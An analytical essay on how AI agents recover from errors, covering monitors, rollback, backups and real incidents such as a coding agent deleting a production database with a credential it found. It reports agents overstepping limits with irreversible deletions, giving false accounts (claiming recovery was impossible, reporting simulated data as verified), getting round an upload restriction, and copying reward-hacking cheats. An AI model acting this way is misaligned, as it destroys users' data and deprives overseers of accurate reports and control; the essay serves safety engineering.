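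After a wrong step, the next step was also 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. In command-line work, 5.3% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one. Many of these later errors were consequences of earlier ones, and the share of errors that were new fell from 58% in the first third of a failed run to 39% in the last third. Still, about 84% of failed runs in the two larger domains ended on a step that looked correct by itself, so a supervisor who checked only the last step would usually have seen nothing wrong.

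The 30.5% average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Among runs with a mistake, agents recovered in 72% of the software runs but only 19% of the command-line runs, which made up about three-quarters of the total.

### Noticing a mistake did not help agents repair it

Within each domain, agents that noticed their first mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. The rates were 76% for both groups in software engineering, and 18% versus 16% in command-line work. (The overall recovery rates for the two domains, 72% and 19%, fall outside these ranges, so the two calculations must cover slightly different runs.) Noticing appears harmful in the combined data only because most of it happened in command-line work, where recovery was rare anyway.

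Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing software test shows the effect of a mistake even if the agent does not recognise the cause, and a passing test confirms the repair. An agent at the command line may realise something is wrong but have no way to confirm a fix. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival game, reports a similar contrast. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as a rejected building site, but struggled to carry out the later stages of a plan when no error message prompted them.

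Chen and colleagues' survey also cites an earlier comparison of three models, in which how often a model detected its own errors didn't predict how often it corrected them. The weakest model, GPT-3.5, corrected 27% of its errors, while the strongest corrected 17%. The errors that stronger models make may be harder to correct.

Rahman and colleagues call their recovery figures directional. An agent that repaired its first mistake but failed for another reason counts as not having recovered. The three conditions also exclude harmless slips, so the 30.5% is not the chance of repairing an ordinary error and can't serve as the per-step repair rate in the model of clean and contaminated runs. In 43% of the failed runs, no single mistake was decisive, so there was no one step to return to.

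### Evidence that nobody used

Wang and colleagues at Villanova University also checked whether their 95 failed runs contained evidence of the error that the agents could have used. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, which left time to catch it. In 68 runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction.

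Usually the contrary evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong state, though four removed part of it. In Magentic-One, for example, the directing agent keeps a progress record that can show when the agents are stuck in a loop. After detecting a loop, it typically changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, and the loop then returned in another form.

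Rollback would have had the same weakness and would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after a restore. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to state that a local restore doesn't reach.

Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs. They didn't rerun any agents to test this.

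A language model, Claude, did the annotation, and the study has no figure for its agreement with human annotators. People had previously labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of their label in 59% of those. Because the sample contains only failures, finding zero successful responses out of 34 is weak evidence of how often such responses work in general. The finding about contrary evidence is more useful because it shows that evidence of the error was often available to a careful reader.

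A larger sample of coding agent runs shows a similar pattern. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,794 command-line coding runs by hand. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until recovery was no longer possible.

### How summaries preserve a mistake

In a long run, the evidence that would expose an error may be lost before anyone looks for it. The record eventually outgrows the model's context, so the harness replaces older parts with a summary. If the summary keeps a wrong conclusion but drops the figures it was based on, the agent has nothing to check the conclusion against in later steps.

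In June 2026, Kwon tested this in *Reclaim Evaluation* with a chain of purchases. At each stage, the model learned of one more purchase and had to give the new running total. Kwon planted a wrong subtotal at the first stage. After each stage, a note of at most 200 characters replaced the conversation. At the end, Kwon told the model where the error was, without giving the right answer, and asked for the correct total.

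One kind of note kept the latest conclusion but dropped the purchases, and the other did the reverse. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 16 chains of each length.

| Stages in chain | Average wrong totals, notes keep conclusions | Corrected at the end, notes keep conclusions | Corrected at the end, notes keep purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 19% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 12% | 100% |
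| 4 | 3.0 | 0% | 69% |
| 8 | 7.0 | 0% | 0% |

The planted error spread to nearly every later total, and after four stages no correction worked. In chains without a planted error, every total was right, so repeated summarising didn't create mistakes by itself. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results. Keeping the purchases worked until they no longer fitted in 200 characters.

Some of this follows from the test's setup, because no model can recompute a total from purchases it no longer has. It is harder to predict what a model will do without the evidence. In a separate test on booking conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong time in 49% of cases when its notes contained a wrong time, and in none when its notes were blank. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to answer in both situations. A wrong summary can therefore be worse than no summary, but only for models that tend to answer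 without the evidence.

Kwon also found a simple way to expose missing evidence. When some purchases had dropped out of the notes, Opus added up the rest and presented the result as the full total in all 96 trials. After Kwon added a line stating how many of the original items the note still contained, Opus pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials. The small Llama model mostly ignored the line.

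Kwon wrote these notes from templates, but summaries written by a model had the same weakness. When a small model summarised conversations of about 25 turns, the share of errors that a later correction could fix fell from 46% to zero as the summaries got shorter. When the model was told to keep whatever someone would need to recompute the answer, the share stayed between 56% and 82%. For the billing agent, this means noting each amount and receipt number as well as the total charged so far.

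### Asking a second model to find the mistake

Having another model look for an agent's errors may not be reliable either. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models complete trajectories and asked each to name the first wrong step. In the two larger domains, the best performers were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found it in 27% of failed software engineering runs, and GPT-5.5, which found it in 32% of failed command-line runs. On the much shorter science runs, the best model reached 63%.

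Knowing roughly where the first mistake happened may be enough for a rollback. The best judges came within three steps of it in about half of the failed runs. In those runs, a harness that went back to a checkpoint three steps before the flagged step would have removed the mistake, though it would have had to repeat some good work.

However, the judges also disagreed about whether a run had gone wrong at all. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but about 39% of the runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 shorter runs with human labels for every step. The models tended to call steps correct and had trouble telling harmless exploration from error. That confusion matters for recovery because undoing harmless exploration discards what the agent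 has learned.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, for this task. It learned from 1,904 labelled trajectories, first by imitating written analyses and then by reinforcement learning. Most steps in a run are correct, so a model could score fairly well by approving everything. To prevent this, part of the reward on failed runs was the share of correct steps Scout recognised multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught, which is zero if it approves every step.

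Scout located first mistakes better than the leading models. The researchers also used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2% when Scout chose, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so Scout's gain is seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, success rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, but another agent in the comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 76.8% on its own.

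### Choosing a finished run is easier than stopping a live one

A model that chooses among finished runs has the full record of each one, including the result. It only has to rank the runs, not identify when each one went wrong. A bad ranking may lead it to pick a bad run over a good one, but it can't spoil a run that was going well. A monitor on a live run has only part of the evidence, has to decide when to act, and can turn a success into a failure by interrupting.

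Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, put this trade-off into a formula. Let F be the share of runs that fail without intervention, R the share of those that intervention rescues, and D the share of successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

F × R − (1 − F) × D

which is positive only if

F > D / (R + D)

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, 89% of runs failed. Intervention rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes, so it would help only if more than 82% of runs failed. The formula predicted that the success rate would rise by about 4.5 points, and in the full test it rose by 2.8. Intervention is much riskier for an agent that usually succeeds, because it can ruin more successful runs. On a set of research questions, one model's success rate fell from 64% to about 38% when the harness undid the model's last action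 each time the monitor predicted failure.

That monitor ranked a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success 94% of the time (an AUROC of 0.94), but following it still lowered one model's success by 6 points. Interrupting that model at random, equally often, lowered success by 8 points. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly. A perfect monitor would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points, while always choosing the better of two finished runs would have raised it by 7 to 11. The monitor was a small model and the interventions were crude, so better designs might do less damage.

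A predictor can also get a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that rates every attempt at the second task as risky gets an AUROC of 0.90 without using any data from the runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance.

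When the researchers compared only runs of the same task by the same agent, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping runs early saved compute only once monitors scored about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger later in a run and weaker for more capable agents. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) likewise found that only a few turns reveal much about a coming failure, and that those turns tend to come late.

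The 0.84 threshold applies to saving computing resources. A wrong payment costs far more than wasted tokens, so a company might accept many false alarms to prevent one. But a monitor that scores 0.50 would pause the billing agent almost at random. Checking every charge before sending it would be more sensible.

Choosing among finished runs requires every candidate to run to the end. As with voting, the harness must hold back external effects until it has chosen a run, or five attempts at the billing job would charge each customer five times.

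### Checks that do not depend on judgement

Some errors can be detected without predicting anything. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) wrote a program that recalculates an agent's stated total from the tool results it received. The program caught 60% of failures, or 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every required tool call, and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, a statistical monitor of the agent's behaviour caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs.

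Dubey then used failed checks to trigger a rollback. The harness returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% for simply trying again, and raised overall success from 52% to 73%, using about one extra model call per run. It worked best when the harness reported which check had failed but gave the agent no corrected values. Most of the agents ran on small models, and Dubey had planted many of the faults, so the rates may not carry over to stronger agents.

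The result still supports detecting an error, going back and trying again, as long as correct work can be defined exactly in code. In the billing job, a program could compare the charges with the file and catch a skipped customer or an invented amount. It would miss the confusion between cents and dollars, because a charge of $12,000 matches the 12000 in the file. Catching that would require information from outside the run, such as the customer's past payments.

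## Whether the effects can be undone

Suppose a check against past payments catches the $12,000 charge, but ten minutes after the agent sent it. A rollback can't return the money, so the remaining harm depends on what the agent changed outside its own state and whether anyone can still undo it.

### Restorable, compensable and irreversible effects

An effect is restorable if someone can return the affected thing to its earlier state, as a programmer can with files under version control. It is compensable if nobody can erase it but a new action can offset it, as a refund offsets a charge. It is irreversible if neither is possible, as when an agent reveals a secret to a stranger, sends an email that a colleague then reads, or destroys the only copy of a file.

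The billing job can produce effects of every class.

| Effect | Class | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure in the agent's notes | Restorable | Nothing, if the checkpoint is older than the error |
| Wrong row in the database | Restorable | Decisions that people based on the row |
| Wrong or duplicate charge | Compensable | Days without the money, perhaps an overdraft fee |
| Skipped customer | Compensable | A late payment |
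| Email with a wrong total | Irreversible once read | Whatever the finance team did before the correction arrived |
| Email containing card numbers | Irreversible once read | The risk of fraud until the banks replace the cards |
| Deleted file of amounts due | Restorable only if another copy exists | Possibly the whole loss |

Whether an action can be undone depends on more than the command. Until April 2026, the hosting company Railway kept a disk for 48 hours if a customer deleted it through the website, but destroyed it at once if a program sent the same instruction. Another provider, Akamai, warns in its manual page *Delete a volume* that a deletion "cannot be undone". Timing also matters, since the harness can withdraw an email only before it goes out. A developer who labels a tool's action reversible therefore needs to state how long that remains true.

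### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers rely on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted before the data was restored.

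According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a disk that PocketOS rented from Railway. It looked for an API token, a credential that programs send with their requests, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. One request with that token deleted the production volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

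*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, confirms the token and the request. The evidence for the agent's reasons comes from Crane's post, which quotes an explanation the agent wrote afterwards. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible but false account of its behaviour.

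The recovery plan relied on volume backups, but Railway stored these in the volume itself, so the same request deleted them. The newest other copy Crane could use was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Stripe went on billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database. The billing job would have the same problem if someone restored the company's database to a point before the three charges.

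The data was then restored, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane complained in his post that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Nearly all the delay therefore came from finding out that a good copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it.

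Early reports disagree on several details. Anysphere makes Cursor, and Anthropic supplied only the model, but Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib calls Cursor a Railway product. Anysphere became a SpaceX subsidiary in August 2026, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026). The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", which matches Crane's first post but not the outcome.

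Crane created the token to manage web domains and says he had no idea it could also delete production data. He claimed that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that this one was the widest kind, with access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. By both accounts, the token had far more power than it needed to manage domains.

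### Three other cases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted a production database of business contacts, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and promised to separate development databases from production ones. As at PocketOS, data that seemed lost was recoverable, so users shouldn't rely on an agent's word about whether data is lost.

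The account of a July 2026 case comes from one developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retold in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands on its own. The agent used Prisma, a program that manages database structure. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow database", which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database as the shadow database.

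Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated instructions. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared completely because the instructions did not include them. Within minutes, the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer what it had done, but this couldn't bring back the data. Backups and copies in other places saved most of the content, but the developer had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

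The command that emptied production was called "migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison. A filter that checked only for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have allowed it. A separate test account with no access to production would have been safer, because the command would have failed whatever production address the agent supplied.

The third case probably involved no agent. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the finished edit of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) had already described the claim as disputed. *Did AI Really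 Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation under the headline but repeats the newspaper's version in the article.

The backup failed, but the loss was repairable because the raw footage survived. Editors could cut the series again from these inputs, though this meant repeating work that *Aftonbladet* put at hundreds of days. The premiere, planned for 22 November, moved to 2027.

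### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

Stories of agents destroying data kept appearing in 2026, including Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. They show that this can happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many runs had the same access and did no damage.

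Public accounts of incidents also can't show how often recovery fails. A developer who restores a deleted folder in two minutes has little reason to write about it. Suppose agents delete something important 1,000 times, and people recover it in 900 of those cases. If 1% of the recoveries and half of the losses become public, readers will hear of 9 recoveries and 50 losses. Recovery will seem to fail about 85% of the time, when it fails 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in reporting has the same effect.

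Some reports don't include the outcome. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the user johanstivenrengifo wrote that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database and a disk holding about 400 MB of production backups while investigating a connection error. The user later marked the thread as solved without explaining whether the data was recovered. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's agent stages all destructive operations for the user to review. Both accounts could be true if the user approved the change without understanding it, but the thread doesn't show whether that happened.

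### Unsafe actions in a known set of runs

A survey of complete runs partly avoids this problem because it includes runs that nobody complained about. Rahman and colleagues audited for safety the 2,518 trajectories they had collected to study first mistakes. They used a keyword search to find candidate actions, then had a language model read the whole run to judge each one.

The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65 unsafe actions, so at most 2.6% of runs contained one. The most common types were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). None of the 65 actions was necessary for the task. Agents took 97% of them without acknowledging any risk, and 75% were irreversible.

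Many of these actions came late in long runs, when the agent was short of disk space or room in its context. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The task's automatic check passed, so the run counted as solved. Another agent killed the process recording its session, and that run also counted as solved.

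Irreversible destructive actions were rare, appearing in between 3 and 14 solved runs, depending on the judge. Other counts in Rahman and colleagues' analysis imply about 1,150 solved runs in total, so the share was between 0.3% and 1.2%. The frequency is therefore uncertain, although the two judges agreed better on what the unsafe actions were like. Most of the runs took place in sandboxes, isolated systems that researchers can throw away, so the audit shows what agents will do more than how much damage they cause in real use.

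Even so, the details are useful for designing safeguards. A harness that asked for approval only when the agent mentioned a risk would have paused about two of the 65 actions. A simple text search for dangerous commands, presumably narrower than the one that proposed the candidates, would have missed 77% of them. Step labels would not have helped much either. In 54% of cases, the step with the unsafe action counted as correct, because annotators had judged only whether a step led the task away from a solution. Clearing the directory, for example, did free enough space to finish the project.

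### Copies the agent cannot reach

Since agents often don't recognise a dangerous action, recovery has to work without their help. A backup helps only if it survives whatever destroys the original, and PocketOS's volume backups were lost with the original data. Copies in different places can be lost this way too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the data of a fund worth $124 billion. Replicating the data across regions did not protect it, and the fund recovered because it also had a backup with another company.

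Railway's disaster backups saved PocketOS, but relying on the host for every copy is also risky. In May 2026, less than a month after the incident, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline. A customer that kept its own backup elsewhere could at least have started rebuilding.

Storing a backup in a separate location does not by itself protect it from an agent. The PocketOS agent searched the developer's machine for a credential and used the one it found. If the password for an outside backup had been in the same folder, the agent could have reached that backup too. The program that writes backups should therefore have permission to add copies but not to delete them, and the agent should not have that program's credentials.

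### Delayed deletion

After the incident, Railway changed its system so that every deletion, including one by a program, takes effect only after 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups. Users can therefore undo a deletion during that time, and Railway does not have to judge whether a request is sensible.

The delay helps only if someone notices in time. Crane knew within minutes because his product stopped working. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. If the agent had deleted something nobody used at weekends, such as last year's invoices, the data would have been gone before anyone returned to work. A company should set the window by how long its staff take to notice a loss, which may be a month for records they open only at month-end.

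Delayed deletion can also confuse the person or program that requested it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, saw a deleted volume still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. Another customer made the same mistake in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) and asked the staff to remove the volume by hand, warning them not to touch the live one in the same project. Repeating the request did no harm, but an agent that believes a deletion has failed might try something more drastic. The reply to a deletion request should state that the deletion is scheduled and when it becomes final, so that the agent has no reason to try again.

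Railway's support bot replied that nobody could shorten the window. This inconveniences customers who want a disk deleted immediately, but a delay that any powerful token could cancel would not have protected PocketOS.

### Separate credentials for destructive actions

A token that blocked either access to production or disk deletion would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The Railway tokens that Abdelwahab describes mainly limit where a program can act, such as to one workspace, project or environment. A token for the staging environment would not have given access to production. But a program that manages production domains needs that access, and limiting it to the production environment would not by itself prevent it from deleting a disk there.

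Crane therefore wants tokens limited by operation as well as by place. Akamai does this in part. It has a separate permission for volumes, so a program that can manage only domains could not delete a volume. But the "read_write" permission covers both changing and deleting a volume, so a program that needs to do the first can also do the second. For the billing job, a company could give the agent a credential that adds database rows and keep the credential that deletes them in a separate program, which runs only after a person approves.

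Crane also asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Typing the volume's name, one of his suggestions, wouldn't meet this standard because an agent can look up the name and type it. Approval by text message works better, as long as the agent can't read the messages. However, people may approve requests without reading them if they receive too many. Requiring approval only for actions that nobody can undo or compensate for would reduce the number of requests.

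### Restore drills

To judge whether recovery will work, a company needs to know how old its newest usable backup is and how long it takes to restore, not just which backups exist. For PocketOS, the newest backup that Crane could reach was three months old, while Railway had one that was almost current. The restoration took half an hour, but it came after more than a day of uncertainty.

In a restore drill, staff load a backup into a separate system, compare it with the original and time the work. A drill that included deleting a test volume would have shown Crane that deleting a volume also deleted its backups. Regular drills might also have revealed the fault in the television series' backup while the finished edit still existed.

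For the billing job, the drill should include the outside services. Staff could restore the previous day's database to a test system and compare it with the payment service's list of charges. They would then find out whether they can rebuild the missing rows from the receipts, and whether the harness tries to charge the same customers again when given the restored database.

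## Whether recovery contains an unsafe agent or only repairs a mistaken one

A restore drill tests whether staff can repair a careless deletion, but not what happens if the agent then deletes the restored copy. Some engineers regard staged effects, narrow permissions and undo as safety measures because they limit harm whatever its cause. Others think these measures only make a well-meaning agent more dependable, and doubt that they would contain an agent that hostile text has misled or one that acts against the people supervising it.

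### Reliability is not safety

Nancy Leveson has spent much of her career separating reliability from safety, since a system can have one without the other. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats reliability as the probability that a part does what its specification requires, and safety as the absence of accidents, which is a property of the whole system rather than of any one part.

In one of her examples, programmers had programmed a computer at an English chemical plant to freeze all its controls and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst to a reactor and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer froze the controls, as specified, while the flow of water was still low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

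The computer caused the damage by responding to a fault exactly as programmed. Stopping is often the safest response for an agent too, but if the billing agent stops after charging a customer and before recording the charge, someone has to record it.

Some recovery mechanisms improve only reliability. With an idempotency key, a payment to a fraudster also happens exactly once.

### The case that these designs contain harm

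A limit on effects works without any estimate of how often the agent goes wrong. Suppose the payment service lets the billing agent charge no more than $500 a day in total, and a person compares the charges with the invoices every morning. Then

greatest wrongful charge = daily limit × days between reviews

which is $500. If the person checks only once a week, it rises to $3,500. The formula contains no success rate and no hazard rate. A better model would make wrongful charges rarer, but the most that customers could lose between reviews would stay the same. It would also be the same whether the agent had misread a file or followed an instruction that a criminal had planted there.

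The cap does not require knowledge of the agent's intentions, which is a large advantage. It does not rely on monitors, early versions of which could barely tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task, or on a model's explanation of its own behaviour, which may be false.

Staging effects and delaying deletions also give people time to review what the agent did. GoEX was based on the same idea. For irreversible actions, Patil and colleagues added narrow permissions, which they called damage confinement.

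In dependable computing, engineers isolate programs so that an error in one can't corrupt another, and they don't need to know whether the error came from a typing slip or an intruder. The theory of arbitrary faults, which includes the Byzantine generals problem, also covers components that act maliciously. Fault tolerance can therefore work against malicious components, provided that enough components are sound and the faulty ones can't tamper with the rest.

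### The case that they only repair mistakes

A majority vote among agents assumes that most of them are sound, which is doubtful when they are copies of one model. The copies have the same training, so if training has given one of them an unwanted aim, the others probably have it too. Copies may also communicate with each other. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI exchanged messages even though the company's systems should have kept them apart, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

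Checks have a similar weakness. Suppose a billing agent proposes one wrong charge in every 1,000, and a check misses one wrong charge in 100. If the agent's errors and the check's are unrelated, one charge in 100,000 is wrong and gets through. But if all of the agent's wrong charges are of the kind the check misses, the rate is back to one in 1,000. Although honest mistakes have no tendency to be of that kind, an agent trying to get a charge through might learn which charges the check misses.

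Retries increase this risk. When a check rejects an honest agent's request, another attempt will often correct it. An agent that keeps making harmful requests gets at least one past the same check with probability

1 − 0.99^n

after n independent attempts, or about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Stronger models may also try for longer. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour on a restriction that blocked it from uploading its work and eventually got round it, where earlier models had given up. A harness built for reliability encourages the agent to keep trying after a refusal. One built for containment should stop the run after a few refusals and call a person, at some cost in unfinished work.

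OpenAI also concludes from its long-running models that checking individual actions is no longer enough to track the intent of a whole run. For example, a hundred small charges may each look ordinary even when their total doesn't. A staging system that reviews one effect at a time would release them all, but a cap on the total would stop further charges once it was reached.

However well it is engineered, rollback restores the agent's conversation and files but doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the agent misbehaved because of something it read, returning to an earlier point may remove the cause, but a tendency that came from training will still be there. Rollback also can't undo the disclosure of a secret to an outsider.

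Easy undo may also change how people use agents. If undo removes 90% of the harm from each bad action, a company that responds by delegating ten times as many actions, with the same share of bad ones, suffers as much harm as before. It suffers more if it also stops reviewing the actions that undo doesn't cover. This is a conjecture about people, but Li saw something similar in a model, when GPT-6 Sol became less careful once it had information about the guard.

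### What each mechanism guarantees against each fault

The two sides mostly have different faults in mind. Hardly anyone disputes that a checkpoint helps after a crash, or expects one to reform an agent that is working against its overseers. The table shows what protection four mechanisms still offer as the assumed fault gets worse. "Independent backups" are copies kept outside the system the agent works in.

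| Fault | Idempotency keys | Rollback | Staged effects | Independent backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No duplicates, if the harness saved the key | Work resumes from the last checkpoint | Unreleased effects wait | Cover a crash that destroys data |
| Isolated mistake | No duplicates, but a wrong charge still goes through once | Removes the mistake from the agent's own state, if somebody notices | A check can catch it before release | Bring back what the agent deleted |
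| Persistently wrong plan | Each wrong action happens once | Clears up leftovers, but the agent may repeat the plan | A check helps if it doesn't share the plan's premise | Bring back the data, until the agent deletes it again |
| Agent misled by hostile text | No protection against new requests | Helps if the checkpoint is older than the text | Hold, if the text can't influence the check | Survive, if the agent can't delete them |
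| Agent acting against its overseers | No protection against new requests | Almost nothing, because the same model resumes | Hold only what the reviewer recognises as harmful | Survive, if the agent can't delete them |

The third row covers more than half of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. Rollback is the wrong remedy for those runs even if the agent had no bad intentions.

The age of the checkpoint matters when hostile text has misled an agent. Ding and colleagues point out that memory poisoned during one ordinary interaction can sit unused and take effect long after the attacker has gone. Filtering the current input doesn't help, because the harmful text is already in the agent's stored state, and every recent checkpoint may contain it. Their survey also lists rollback as a new attack surface. Even without an attacker, restoring a checkpoint that includes the agent's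 permissions can bring back one that somebody has since revoked, so permissions should be stored elsewhere.

In the last row, the outcome depends almost entirely on what the agent can reach. Staging covers only the effects that pass through it, so an agent that finds a direct credential, as the one at PocketOS did, can bypass it. Backups stay useful longest because they don't need the agent to cooperate or anyone to understand its motives. But they protect only against data loss, not against money sent to the wrong account or a secret that has left the company.

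### Refusing an action is cheaper than repairing it

Xu's fault-injection study tested the refusal of unauthorised actions as well as recovery from crashes. In 100 trials, the harness received an action whose authorisation was invalid or out of date. A version that carried out actions by default executed all 100, while a version that refused any action without valid authorisation executed none.

Xu got that result from the simplest version with the check, which had no permanent ledger of actions and no way to reconcile its records after a crash. This version was at least as fast as the one that checked nothing, and the sevenfold slowdown of the full harness came from its other parts. In this system, at least, containment could be separated from recovery.

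The check tests only whether an action is permitted, not whether it is sensible. If the agent is authorized to charge any amount, a $12,000 charge passes.

Xu also says the study doesn't establish that the sealed records would withstand an adversary who controls all the local copies or holds the verification key. An outside attacker would rarely have that access, but an agent may have it if it runs on the same machine as its harness with the same permissions. Xu adds that an idempotency key isn't a secret and doesn't help if the service ignores it.

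### A rejected cheat still influences other agents

A harness often recovers from a bad result by rejecting it and asking for another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how well rejection works when other agents can still see the rejected result. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making that test pass. The 17 experiments used six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, most of which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

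Only 7% of Luna agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The next table gives the Luna results that are relevant to recovery.

| What happened first | Agents that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The record accepted a teammate's cheat, then noted that an audit had reversed this | 68% | 96% without the note |
| An AI reviewer judged a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% | No direct comparison |
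| The agent saw an accepted cheat, then got a new problem in the same conversation | 70% | 32% after an empty record |
| As above, but a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% after an empty record |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record cheated. It's hard to tell how many of them would have cheated anyway. When no cheat was visible, the same model cheated between 0% and 44% of the time, depending on the experiment. Much of that range came from one sentence in the instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but not the sentence.

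The audit experiment is a cleaner test because only the note about the reversal changed. Reversing the cheat helped, but most agents still copied it. The reversal worked like a compensating action rather than a rollback, because the code was still there for others to read. It was also the only code in view that passed the faulty test. Agents were also likely to cheat when the record presented an accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 did so again.

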